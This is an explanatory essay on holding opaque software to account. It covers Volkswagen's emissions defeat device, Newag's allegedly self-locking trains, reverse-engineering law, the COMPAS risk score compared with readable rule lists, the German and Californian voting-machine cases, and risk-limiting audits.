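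These results, published in May 2014, came from black-box testing, so they showed a large gap between laboratory and road emissions but not its cause. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted to the defeat device only after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

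Regulators then made their tests less predictable. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car on driving patterns it had not announced. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step procedure for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing the vehicle without reading its code.

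### What the firmware revealed

Someone who can read the firmware can find which conditions will trigger a change. In a talk transcribed on Amara, the engineer Felix Domke describes finding the "acoustic function" in the firmware of his own Volkswagen Sharan. He confirmed what it did by driving the official test pattern and recording the data.

Domke also co-wrote the 2017 study, as did Thorsten Holz, who has since criticised AI companies for leaving outsiders unable to verify their incidents. The team built a program called CurveDiff to search for the device automatically. Bosch's firmware had a standard routine for looking up a value on a stored curve. CurveDiff found every use of that routine, then picked out pairs of lookups where both took the same time value as input and the firmware checked whether a single distance lay between the two results. It then compared the curves with the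 published test patterns.

The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware files from Volkswagen Group cars and completed the analysis for 924. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 (44%) of these. In 333 of the 406, at least one test profile was active. In the other 73, the settings made every profile impossible to match, so the code was present but Volkswagen had not switched it on. Analysing a file took under two minutes on average, far less than a session on the rollers.

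The 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagens with cheating software, because the files were not a random sample. They came from the company's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines and trade firmware online, and one car model could appear many times. The team also could not be certain that every document from the enthusiasts was authentic, although it checked important parts against the code.

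CurveDiff looked for curves, so it could not have found the timer that the team discovered when it examined a Fiat 500X by hand. The timer amounted to a much simpler defeat device. It reduced how often the car cleaned out its nitrogen oxide trap once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time most official tests are over. Fiat Chrysler had said in 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared.

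The road tests came first, and CurveDiff worked because the researchers already knew what kind of trick to look for. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes one of them as saying that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". That seems right, but a regulator who only read code could also have missed the device. The firmware was most useful for countering excuses. A company can blame the weather for high emissions, but it would have a much harder time finding an innocent reason for code that checks whether a drive matches the timing of an official test and turns down the pollution controls when it doesn't.

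### Trains that stopped in rival workshops

Newag makes the Impuls, an electric train that several Polish regional railways use. The Lower Silesian Railway sent some of its Impuls trains to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), for major maintenance. The trains would not start afterwards, although the mechanics could find nothing wrong.

According to RAILTARGET, two trains were already stuck when SPS tried to tow one of them away with a third, working train, which then stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. Eventually more than half of the trains were out of service, and the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

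SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day. One of its employees searched online for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). SPS signed a contract with the group.

Neither SPS nor the researchers had the source code, the version that programmers write and can read, so the researchers had to copy the compiled program, a long series of machine instructions, from the trains' control computers. They used an algorithm to compare the code from trains that ran with code from trains that did not, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair Nightmare*. Most of the code in two trains of the same type should be identical, so the comparison greatly reduced how much they had to decipher.

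The researchers reported finding several conditions that could immobilise a train. One was a counter that locked the train if it stood idle for too many days. Another used the train's GPS position to detect that it was at an independent workshop, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). In a talk in Hamburg in December 2023, they described others, including a lock triggered by replacing certain parts and a date after which one train would report a nonexistent compressor fault. They also described an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released a locked train.

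An idle-day counter might have an innocent purpose, since a train that has stood for weeks may need checking before it carries passengers. The workshop coordinates are much harder to explain, because a train is no more dangerous inside a competitor's building than in a siding. A safety lock would also normally show the driver why the train had stopped and how to get it inspected. If the researchers have described the code accurately, it looks like a way to keep maintenance work for Newag.

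The researchers first took their findings to the authorities and went public after about a year without much progress. "We didn't intend to become whistleblowers," one of them, Sergiusz Bazański, told Gizmodo.

### Newag's denial and the court cases

Newag says it never programmed its trains to lock in this way. It commissioned an expert at a scientific institution to audit the Impuls software, and says the audit did not confirm the mechanisms the researchers described, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. The company also says it told law enforcement before the researchers went public that it suspected someone of modifying its software without permission.

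The audit deserves some weight, but how much depends on which software the expert examined. Manufacturers can update a train's software, so a clean copy from a later date would show little about what the train was running when it would not move. A court could settle much of the question by having its own expert compare files copied from the stranded trains with Newag's archive of released versions.

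Newag has suggested tampering, so someone else may have put the locks there. But the company has since accepted that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software, as Woźniak reported in *Newag admits* when the Warsaw copyright case opened on 28 August 2024. This doesn't prove who wrote the code, but it removes the most obvious alternative suspects.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag had begun legal proceedings by July 2024, alleging defamation and gross copyright infringement. By March 2026 it had two cases against the SPS workshop and individual researchers from Dragon Sector. According to Spider's Web, Newag was seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk for harm to its reputation and other claims. Both cases were still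 running in May 2026.

Poland's competition and consumer protection office has opened a preliminary inquiry into Newag's market practices. Newag says it is cooperating with the internal security and anti-corruption agencies. It has also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, an MP who raised the matter in the infrastructure committee and on social media, so it can take her to court. She says she has a right and a duty to ask about passenger safety and state control of train software, according to Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls*. The committee cancelled the meeting at which it was due to consider the request.

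### The law on looking inside

Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to work out how it operates. Software makers can often use copyright law against it, because reading a program usually means copying it, and copying needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies.

The United States added a second barrier in 1998 with Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking mainly of pirated films and music, but the rule also covers the software in a car or a tractor. A tractor's owner can therefore break the law by getting past a lock to diagnose a fault, even without distributing a copy of the software.

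The Act has permanent exceptions for purposes such as making programs work together and some security testing, but their conditions are narrow. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2015, campaigners asked for exemptions to let owners repair and modify vehicle software and to let researchers examine it for safety and security problems. Car manufacturers and the tractor maker John Deere opposed these exemptions.

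The EPA did too. In a July 2015 letter, it warned that owners mostly modify engine software to gain power or save fuel, that these changes often raise emissions, and that the locks helped prevent them. Two months later, it publicly accused Volkswagen of hiding a defeat device in engine software.

The timing was embarrassing for the agency, but its worry was reasonable. In 2020 its enforcement staff estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, which is close to the number of diesels with defeat devices that Volkswagen Group sold in the United States. The removals also show how poorly the locks worked, since people willing to break the law got past them. A university laboratory is more likely than such people to obey a ban, or to drop a project when its lawyers are unsure.

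The Librarian granted both exemptions in October 2015 but delayed most of their effect for a year so that the EPA and other agencies could prepare. Until 2018, the repair exemption did not cover mechanics working for an owner. The law still bans the sale of most tools for breaking the locks, so an owner may be allowed to inspect the code but have no practical way to do it.

It is hard to say whether the ban delayed the discovery of Volkswagen's fraud. The West Virginia engineers measured exhaust without needing to break a lock. Few independent researchers had a reason to study engine firmware before those results came out, though the ban may have discouraged some who did.

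The European Union's software directive is more permissive in some ways. A lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract cannot take this right away. Decompiling, which means turning machine instructions back into something closer to source code, is more restricted. The directive's main exception allows it only when it is indispensable for making another program work with the decompiled one, and limits how people may use the results. Looking for a hidden lock does not fit that exception well.

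In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program as far as necessary to correct errors that affect its operation. A contract can regulate how the purchaser does this but cannot prohibit it entirely. The case arose after a Belgian government body decompiled software it was licensed to use so that it could disable a faulty function.

This ruling could help SPS and Dragon Sector, since a train that will not start has an obvious defect. But they would have to show that they were acting for the railway as the lawful user, and a lock added on purpose may not count as an "error". That second argument would be awkward for Newag, which says there was no lock. The ruling is also about repairing a program and barely addresses publishing findings, which is the subject of Newag's claims over its reputation.

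### Safety, tampering and the right to read

Newag argues in its court documents that outsiders who interfere with a train's code could endanger passengers. In general, this is a serious concern. If a workshop altered braking software without the manufacturer's test equipment, any fault might first appear at 120 km/h with passengers on board, and investigators might struggle to establish who was responsible. Carmakers can make the same argument about steering and airbags.

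The argument applies much more to changing software than to reading it. A copy of a train's program on a researcher's laptop cannot affect the train's brakes. Researchers may find flaws in the code that would help a saboteur, but they can report those privately. The law can also treat reading and changing software separately. The Clean Air Act already forbids people from disabling a car's emission controls, whether or not copyright law lets them read the code.

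The code that inspection found in these two cases would be hard to defend as a safety feature. Volkswagen's code increased pollution, and the behaviour that Dragon Sector reported took working trains out of service. Two cases can't show how often manufacturers hide such code, because firmware with nothing to hide rarely makes the news. But they do show that a manufacturer's safety argument is weak evidence about what its software contains, since honest and dishonest companies would both make it.

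Regulators could avoid much of the conflict with a version of Zittrain's escrow, in which manufacturers give an independent laboratory a copy of the exact software in each approved vehicle. The laboratory could check that vehicles in service run the same version. If a road test or a stranded train gave it a reason to, it could also read the code without breaking any lock. A railway with a disabled train in its workshop would still need an answer within days, and if the laboratory took months, the railway would probably hire its own hackers again.

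## COMPAS: a secret risk score compared with a rule anyone can read

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), says openly that part of the program is a trade secret, whereas Volkswagen hid even the existence of its defeat device. Researchers have tested whether courts get more accurate predictions in return for accepting this secrecy.

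COMPAS starts from 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on a Swiss risk tool. Some concern the defendant's criminal record, and others whether a parent has ever been in prison or how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS uses the answers to calculate one score for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of violent crime. Each score runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. A sample questionnaire is public, but Equivant does not disclose how the program weighs the answers.

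Secrecy is probably the only thing that makes COMPAS hard to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the calculation if the company published it. Courts and parole boards use the scores when they decide on bail, sentences and early release. By 2018 COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

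### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, and the judge gave him six years in prison, citing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

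Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not challenge the validity of a secret calculation. He also objected that the program took his sex into account.

The state's supreme court rejected both arguments in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on his questionnaire, and that sex was an acceptable factor if it made the predictions more accurate. The court also reasoned that the score had not decided the sentence, since the trial judge had other reasons for it.

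The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, although they may consider it when asking, for example, whether an offender could safely live in the community under supervision. The scores must also come with warnings, as the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The warnings tell the judge that:

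- the owner has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin;
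- its designers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling and added that judges who consider a score must explain their reasoning about it on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

These warnings are accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge could act on them. A judge who reads a score of 8 and a notice that its calculation is secret knows to be careful, but not whether 8 is too high or too low. For example, Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to combine that with the score. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though anyone who could read the formula would see it at once.

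The right to check one's answers is also less useful than it sounds. If clerks get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. A defendant may notice that his form records five changes of address when he moved once, but without the weights, neither he nor his lawyer can tell whether the mistake raised his score by three points or had no effect.

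### Two facts against 137

ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, together with records of who faced a new charge within two years. Researchers could therefore compare COMPAS with other methods without knowing how it calculated its scores.

For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) took 1,000 of these cases and recruited 400 people online. They showed each person short descriptions of 50 defendants and asked who would reoffend. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Because 48% of the defendants did reoffend, predicting that none of them would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

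The two researchers then fitted a simple formula that used two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A formula that used seven facts did no better, at 66.6%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. None of these methods is very accurate. Much of what decides whether people reoffend, such as finding work, may happen after they fill in the questionnaire.

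The comparison with untrained people drew the most attention, but it has held up less well than the comparison with the formula. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple formula. They then tried three other datasets, and in all of them people did worse than the commercial tools. The gap was widest when participants were not told after each guess whether they had been right, and judges seldom get that kind of feedback. The simple formulas did not fall behind the commercial tools. For violent crime in Broward County, the formula and COMPAS were both right 89% of the time, but only 11% of these defendants committed a violent crime, so predicting that nobody would do so is also right 89% of the time.

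Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked people by risk, and here additional information did help. In one state's data, they gave their formula 15 facts about each offender, including employment and drug use. The half of the offenders it ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for LSI-R, an established risk tool, and 58% for human judgment. So two facts are not always enough, but the best-performing method was still a weighted sum that its owner could print on a page.

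These comparisons may be unfair to COMPAS in two ways. Most of them turn its ten-point scale into a yes or no, which discards the difference between a 5 and a 10. They also come largely from one Florida county, and a formula fitted to local data has an advantage over a national product. But that advantage is also a reason to prefer a local formula to COMPAS. Wang and Han found in 2020 that readable models predicted reoffending as well as opaque ones and existing tools, and suggested that models might be more accurate if trained separately for each place and kept up to date. A court can do that more easily with a formula it is allowed to see and change.

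### The CORELS rule list

Rudin and other researchers looked for something even simpler. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that learns a short list of if-then rules. A person reads the list from the top and stops at the first rule that fits.

CORELS scores each possible list by adding the share of training cases it gets wrong to a fixed amount for every rule. This total is the list's penalty. For the Broward County data, the fixed amount was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so the program takes a partial list and calculates the lowest penalty any completed version could have. If that is no lower than the penalty of the best complete list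 found so far, the program discards all the completed versions at once. When no candidates remain, it has proved that no list made from the same ingredients has a lower penalty on the training data.

This is the list:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
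3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Suppose Adam is 23 and has two prior offences. He is too old for rule 1 but fits rule 2, which predicts a new arrest. Ben is 24 and has three prior offences. He is too old for rules 1 and 2, and rule 3 requires at least four offences, so rule 4 applies and predicts no new arrest.

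Ben has the longer record but gets the better prediction because he is a year older. Adam's lawyer could point this out to a judge in one sentence. She could also ask how firm the age limit is. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time and using slightly different age bands. Seven of the resulting lists applied the second rule only to people aged 21 or 22, and would have predicted no arrest for either man. The other three had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25, and would have predicted an arrest for both. So the prediction about Adam depends partly on which cases were in the training data. COMPAS may have similarly arbitrary boundaries, but a defendant cannot find them.

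In those ten runs, the CORELS lists were right for an average of 66.5% of the people left out of the training data, and COMPAS for 66.0%. The difference is negligible, since results varied by nearly two percentage points between runs. The two methods may still make different mistakes, so many defendants could get a different prediction if a court replaced one with the other.

### What a readable rule reveals about race

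In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was racially biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk score, according to *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper on regulation.

The CORELS list doesn't mention race, yet its errors fall on black and white defendants in much the same way as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the list treats youth and past crimes as signs of higher risk, and black defendants in the Broward County data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, against 2.6 for white defendants. The list's readability didn't make its predictions fair, but it did show that the argument should be about whether a court should count a long record in full if heavier policing may have helped to produce it.

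ProPublica had the COMPAS scores but not the formula, so it built a statistical model of the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate scores that were calculated without it. The charge against COMPAS might be false, but outsiders cannot settle the matter while the formula is secret, and that hurts its owner too.

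### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Many companies and researchers hope to keep an opaque model and explain it afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first and that people can read. Rudin argues that decisions that can seriously harm someone should instead use interpretable models, which people can follow from the start.

Her main argument is a dilemma. If the explanation matches the opaque model in every case, it gives the same answers and people can read it, so there is no reason to keep the opaque model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether his case is one of them. Even a perfect match in the answers would not show that the two models use the same factors, as the dispute over race and COMPAS illustrates.

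The dilemma applies to explanations of a whole model, but some explanations cover only a single decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by running the model again with the lower figure, so the statement can be exactly true even if nobody understands the rest of the model. Rudin replies that such statements give too little information for serious decisions, partly because they don't help anyone weigh facts that were never in the database. That seems right for sentencing. Loomis could have learned that his score would have been 7 if he were two years older and still not known whether the program used age sensibly. The statement about debt may be enough for a borrower who mainly wants to know how to qualify next time.

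Rudin's argument would matter much less if readable models were usually worse at predicting. She calls it a myth that they must be worse, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, and says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods her team tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more than the choice of method, because the team could find and correct faults in the data and false assumptions.

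She admits that readable models take work. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and an expert in the field has to decide what counts as readable. Companies also have little reason to make the effort, since it is difficult to charge for each use of a rule that fits on a card. She considers a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task, which would also help a court or hospital decide what to buy.

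### Images, language and newer models for tables

The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tables like Broward County's, where each column means something by itself. A computer receives a photograph as millions of numbers, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be meaningless to a person. Neural networks recognise images far better than hand-written rules do, and no model that a person can follow step by step can translate a letter or answer a question in ordinary language nearly as well as they can.

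Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. In one approach, the program labels a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of stored examples, which it can show to the user. A doctor could then see that the program had matched a shadow on an X-ray to a known tumour. This is useful, but the network that measures the resemblance is still opaque, so a person can follow only the last part of the calculation.

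A neural network that reads medical images can also do harm by relying on a shortcut that people can't see. Rudin cites one that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could improve the network's predictions in one hospital and make them worse in another.

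Her claim needs regular retesting, even for tables. In 2025 the developers of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from small tables, reported that it beat the usual methods on many datasets. That does not show that it would beat a short rule at predicting reoffending, where the extra information in COMPAS improved accuracy so little. But where an opaque model is much more accurate, insisting on a readable one would mean accepting more wrong decisions, which a hospital might reasonably refuse to do for cancer screening.

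Some tasks can be divided between a language model and a published rule. The model could extract a defendant's age and number of prior offences from his file, and the rule could use them to estimate his risk. Nobody could follow how the model read the file, but a clerk could check the two numbers against the file in a few minutes.

### Whether seeing the workings helps people catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. They mostly found that seeing how a model worked made people less likely to notice when it went wrong, which challenges the usual assumption that readable models make errors easier to catch.

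The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with help from a statistical model. Some saw a model that used two facts about each flat, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, half could see how the model turned the facts into a price and half saw only its answer. All of them saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

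The two-fact model was simple enough to work out by hand. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount. It did not use the number of bedrooms, so its predictions could be badly wrong for flats with odd layouts. At the end of the test, the researchers showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction.

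People who could see how the two-fact model worked were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they followed its advice on ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's answers, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the odd flat, people who could see how a model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

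In the third experiment, however, participants wrote down their own estimate of each flat's price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected the mistake about as well as those who did not. The researchers suspected that the figures on the screen had distracted people from the flat itself. In the fourth experiment they therefore showed some participants a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the price if they did not get the message, but made no significant difference if they did.

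The participants were members of the public paid $1 to $2.50 to make quick guesses about flats, and a judge deciding a defendant's case might look more carefully. The models were also all of one type. Still, the effect appeared in three of the four experiments, and nothing in the results suggests that printing a formula beside a risk score would make judges better at spotting its mistakes. A court that wants judges to catch errors would probably do better to have them record their own view before seeing the score, and to flag unusual cases.

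The researchers, however, had found the model's weakness by studying how it worked. They saw that its figure of $350,000 per bathroom would produce absurd prices for some layouts, and designed a flat to exploit it. The participants had the same figure on their screens, but nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. Openness seems to help people who have the time and a reason to search for mistakes, such as auditors and defence lawyers, more than it helps people working through a queue of cases. Loomis, facing a six-year sentence, had good reason to look for a mistake in his score, so the experiments are a poor argument for keeping the formula from him.

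## Voting machines whose results citizens must be able to check

Eric Loomis wanted to see the formula behind his risk score because he had no other way to check it. But if voters mark paper ballots, people can check a machine's count by recounting the ballots by hand, without knowing anything about the machine. Checking results this way is the main alternative to understanding the machine.

In the German federal election of 2005, about two million people voted on Dutch-made Nedap machines, which left no paper to recount. Two citizens challenged the election, and on 3 March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

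### What the Nedap machines recorded

Voters pressed keys on a panel that looked like a ballot paper, and a small display showed their choice. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the machine stored votes only on a removable memory module, counted them itself when voting ended and printed the totals. During the day, polling staff could see only that the number of voters went up by one with each vote.

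Suppose 700 people vote at a polling station and the machine reports 400 votes for one party and 300 for another. Staff can compare the total with their list of voters, but it will still be 700 if faulty software has moved 60 votes from one party to the other. Rereading the memory module, or even printing its contents as ballot papers, will reproduce the same 60 false votes. Horizon's false deliveries at Bellsbank escaped the bookkeeping checks for much the same reason.

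The government relied on testing instead. A federal technical institute examined sample machines, the interior ministry approved the model, and the manufacturer declared that the machines it supplied matched the sample. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Each machine could display a checksum, a number calculated from its program that should change if anyone alters the program. But the machine's own software calculated the checksum, so the complainants argued that altered software could display the expected number.

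The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the Court about its 2006 tests of a similar Dutch model. Someone with brief training could replace the chip holding the program in under five minutes. The new chip could fix a party's share of the vote in advance and avoid detection in a test election, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions during laboratory tests. The ministry answered that paper elections carried similar risks, and that a cheat would also have to get past each local authority's storage arrangements.

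### Why official testing was not enough

The Court reasoned that the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law require elections to be public. All essential steps of an election must be open to public examination unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. When an election uses electronic machines, citizens must be able to check "reliably and without special expert knowledge" how votes are cast and how the result is worked out.

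The strictest of the four standards of understanding requires that everyone a system affects can follow how it works. The Court also wanted everyone to be able to check the result, but it did not require anyone to understand the machine. It would accept a machine that printed a paper record for the voter to inspect, or a scanner that read paper ballots, because people could then check the result against the paper.

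Official testing could not replace checks by citizens. It takes place long before the vote, and only specialists can evaluate it, so citizens have to trust their judgment. The Court did not decide the complaint about the code's secrecy, but remarked that even publishing the code would make no major contribution to the checking that the constitution requires. Most voters could not read the code, and those who could would still not know whether the machine at their polling station was running it.

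The Court was strict partly because of scale. Rigging a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one change to a program can affect every machine that runs it. The Court said machines could keep a separate record and still prevent spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, the benefits their defenders cited. It gave little weight to speed, since the constitution doesn't require a result soon after the polls close, and German paper elections usually produce one within hours. It accepted less public scrutiny of postal voting, though, because that allows more people to take part.

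The Federal Constitutional Court let the 2005 result stand. According to its press summary, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), nothing indicated that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, so the interest in keeping the elected parliament prevailed. This was sensible, since the defect might not have changed the result. But one complainant had argued that the machines made manipulation impossible to prove, and the lack of evidence is less reassuring because the machines kept no record that could have provided it. Germany has since held its federal elections on paper.

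### What experts found in California

In 2007 California gave outside experts the access that Germany's interior ministry had refused. Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, commissioned the University of California to review voting systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Counties with 9 million of the state's 15.7 million registered voters used these systems, according to UC Santa Barbara. Teams read the source code and documents, and "red teams" tried to break into the machines. The review involved 42 researchers in all, according to Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released*.

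In *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner, who led the code review, told other security researchers that the reviewers had found significant security problems in all three systems. Sequoia had invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which just added a few letters to the end. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". A person with no special access could put a virus on one machine, and it could spread to every other machine in the county. With Diebold's machines, an infected memory card could infect the county's computers on election night, which could then infect the cards for the next election.

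Diebold's system had already passed federal testing. Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, found the software testing laboratory's 16-page report too thin for a reader to judge whether the system met the standards. They also found many differences between the system California had certified and the one Diebold supplied for the review.

The researchers learned far more than the laboratory had reported, but their inspection had limits. They had about six weeks to review Sequoia's system, which had over 800,000 lines of code. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) estimates that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour in ideal conditions. At that rate, one engineer would need about 8,000 hours, or four working years, to read the code once. The team therefore concentrated on the parts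 that seemed most important for security. They warned that such a review was particularly unlikely to find a deliberately hidden back door, and they did not check that the code they read matched the software in the machines.

The manufacturers objected to the researchers' methods. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* quotes Hart's complaint that the researchers had "unfettered access" to its source code, and Sequoia's that the procedures were "unrealistic". Sequoia's complaint was partly justified. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, explains that the red teams made no allowance for the locks, seals and procedures that counties might use, so their success doesn't show how easily someone could rig a real election. Hart's complaint was weaker, because Blaze and colleagues thought a sophisticated attacker could probably match the attacks they described without open access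 to the code.

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and then reapproved them with conditions. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens for early voting, but on election day they could use only one per polling place, to serve voters with disabilities. Staff had to count by hand every vote cast on them, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Bowen also ordered tighter security, but the hand count would protect the result even if that security failed.

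### Software independence

In 2006, Rivest and Wack proposed a general rule for avoiding dependence on voting software in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault or alteration in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may contain faults that nobody has found, but if one of them changes the winner, people must be able to discover that without relying on the software.

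The Nedap machines fail this test because a fault could change both the result and the only record of the votes. A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots passes, since a hand count would expose a false result. A stricter version of the test, strong software independence, also requires officials to be able to work out the correct result without holding the election again. Well-kept paper ballots usually make that possible.

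It is less certain that citizens can check a touchscreen that prints each vote. Blaze and colleagues found that someone who tampered with Sequoia's software could also make the paper record wrong, so the system's safety depends on voters reading what it prints. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers described in 2020, machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Fewer than 7% of the participants who were not prompted to check their ballots reported a problem to a poll worker. A voter who does notice an error can usually cancel the ballot and try again, but she cannot prove that the mistake was the machine's and not hers. The subpostmaster at Dalmellington had the same problem with her four receipts.

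### How a risk-limiting audit works

Stored paper ballots make errors detectable, but someone still has to examine them. The statistician Philip Stark devised the risk-limiting audit, which determines how many ballots officials need to examine. The teaching notes *Auditing Elections* define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, meaning one where a full hand count would find a different winner. With a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which replaces the reported result. The limit isn't the probability that the announced winner lost, which also depends on how common serious faults are.

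The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit. It requires only the ability to draw ballots at random from all those cast (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020).

1. Officials store the paper ballots securely and list how many are in each box, so that they can find, say, ballot 212 in box 37.
2. They choose a risk limit before looking at any ballots.
3. They roll dice in public to start a random number generator, which picks the ballots. Every ballot has the same chance at each draw, and the same one can come up twice.
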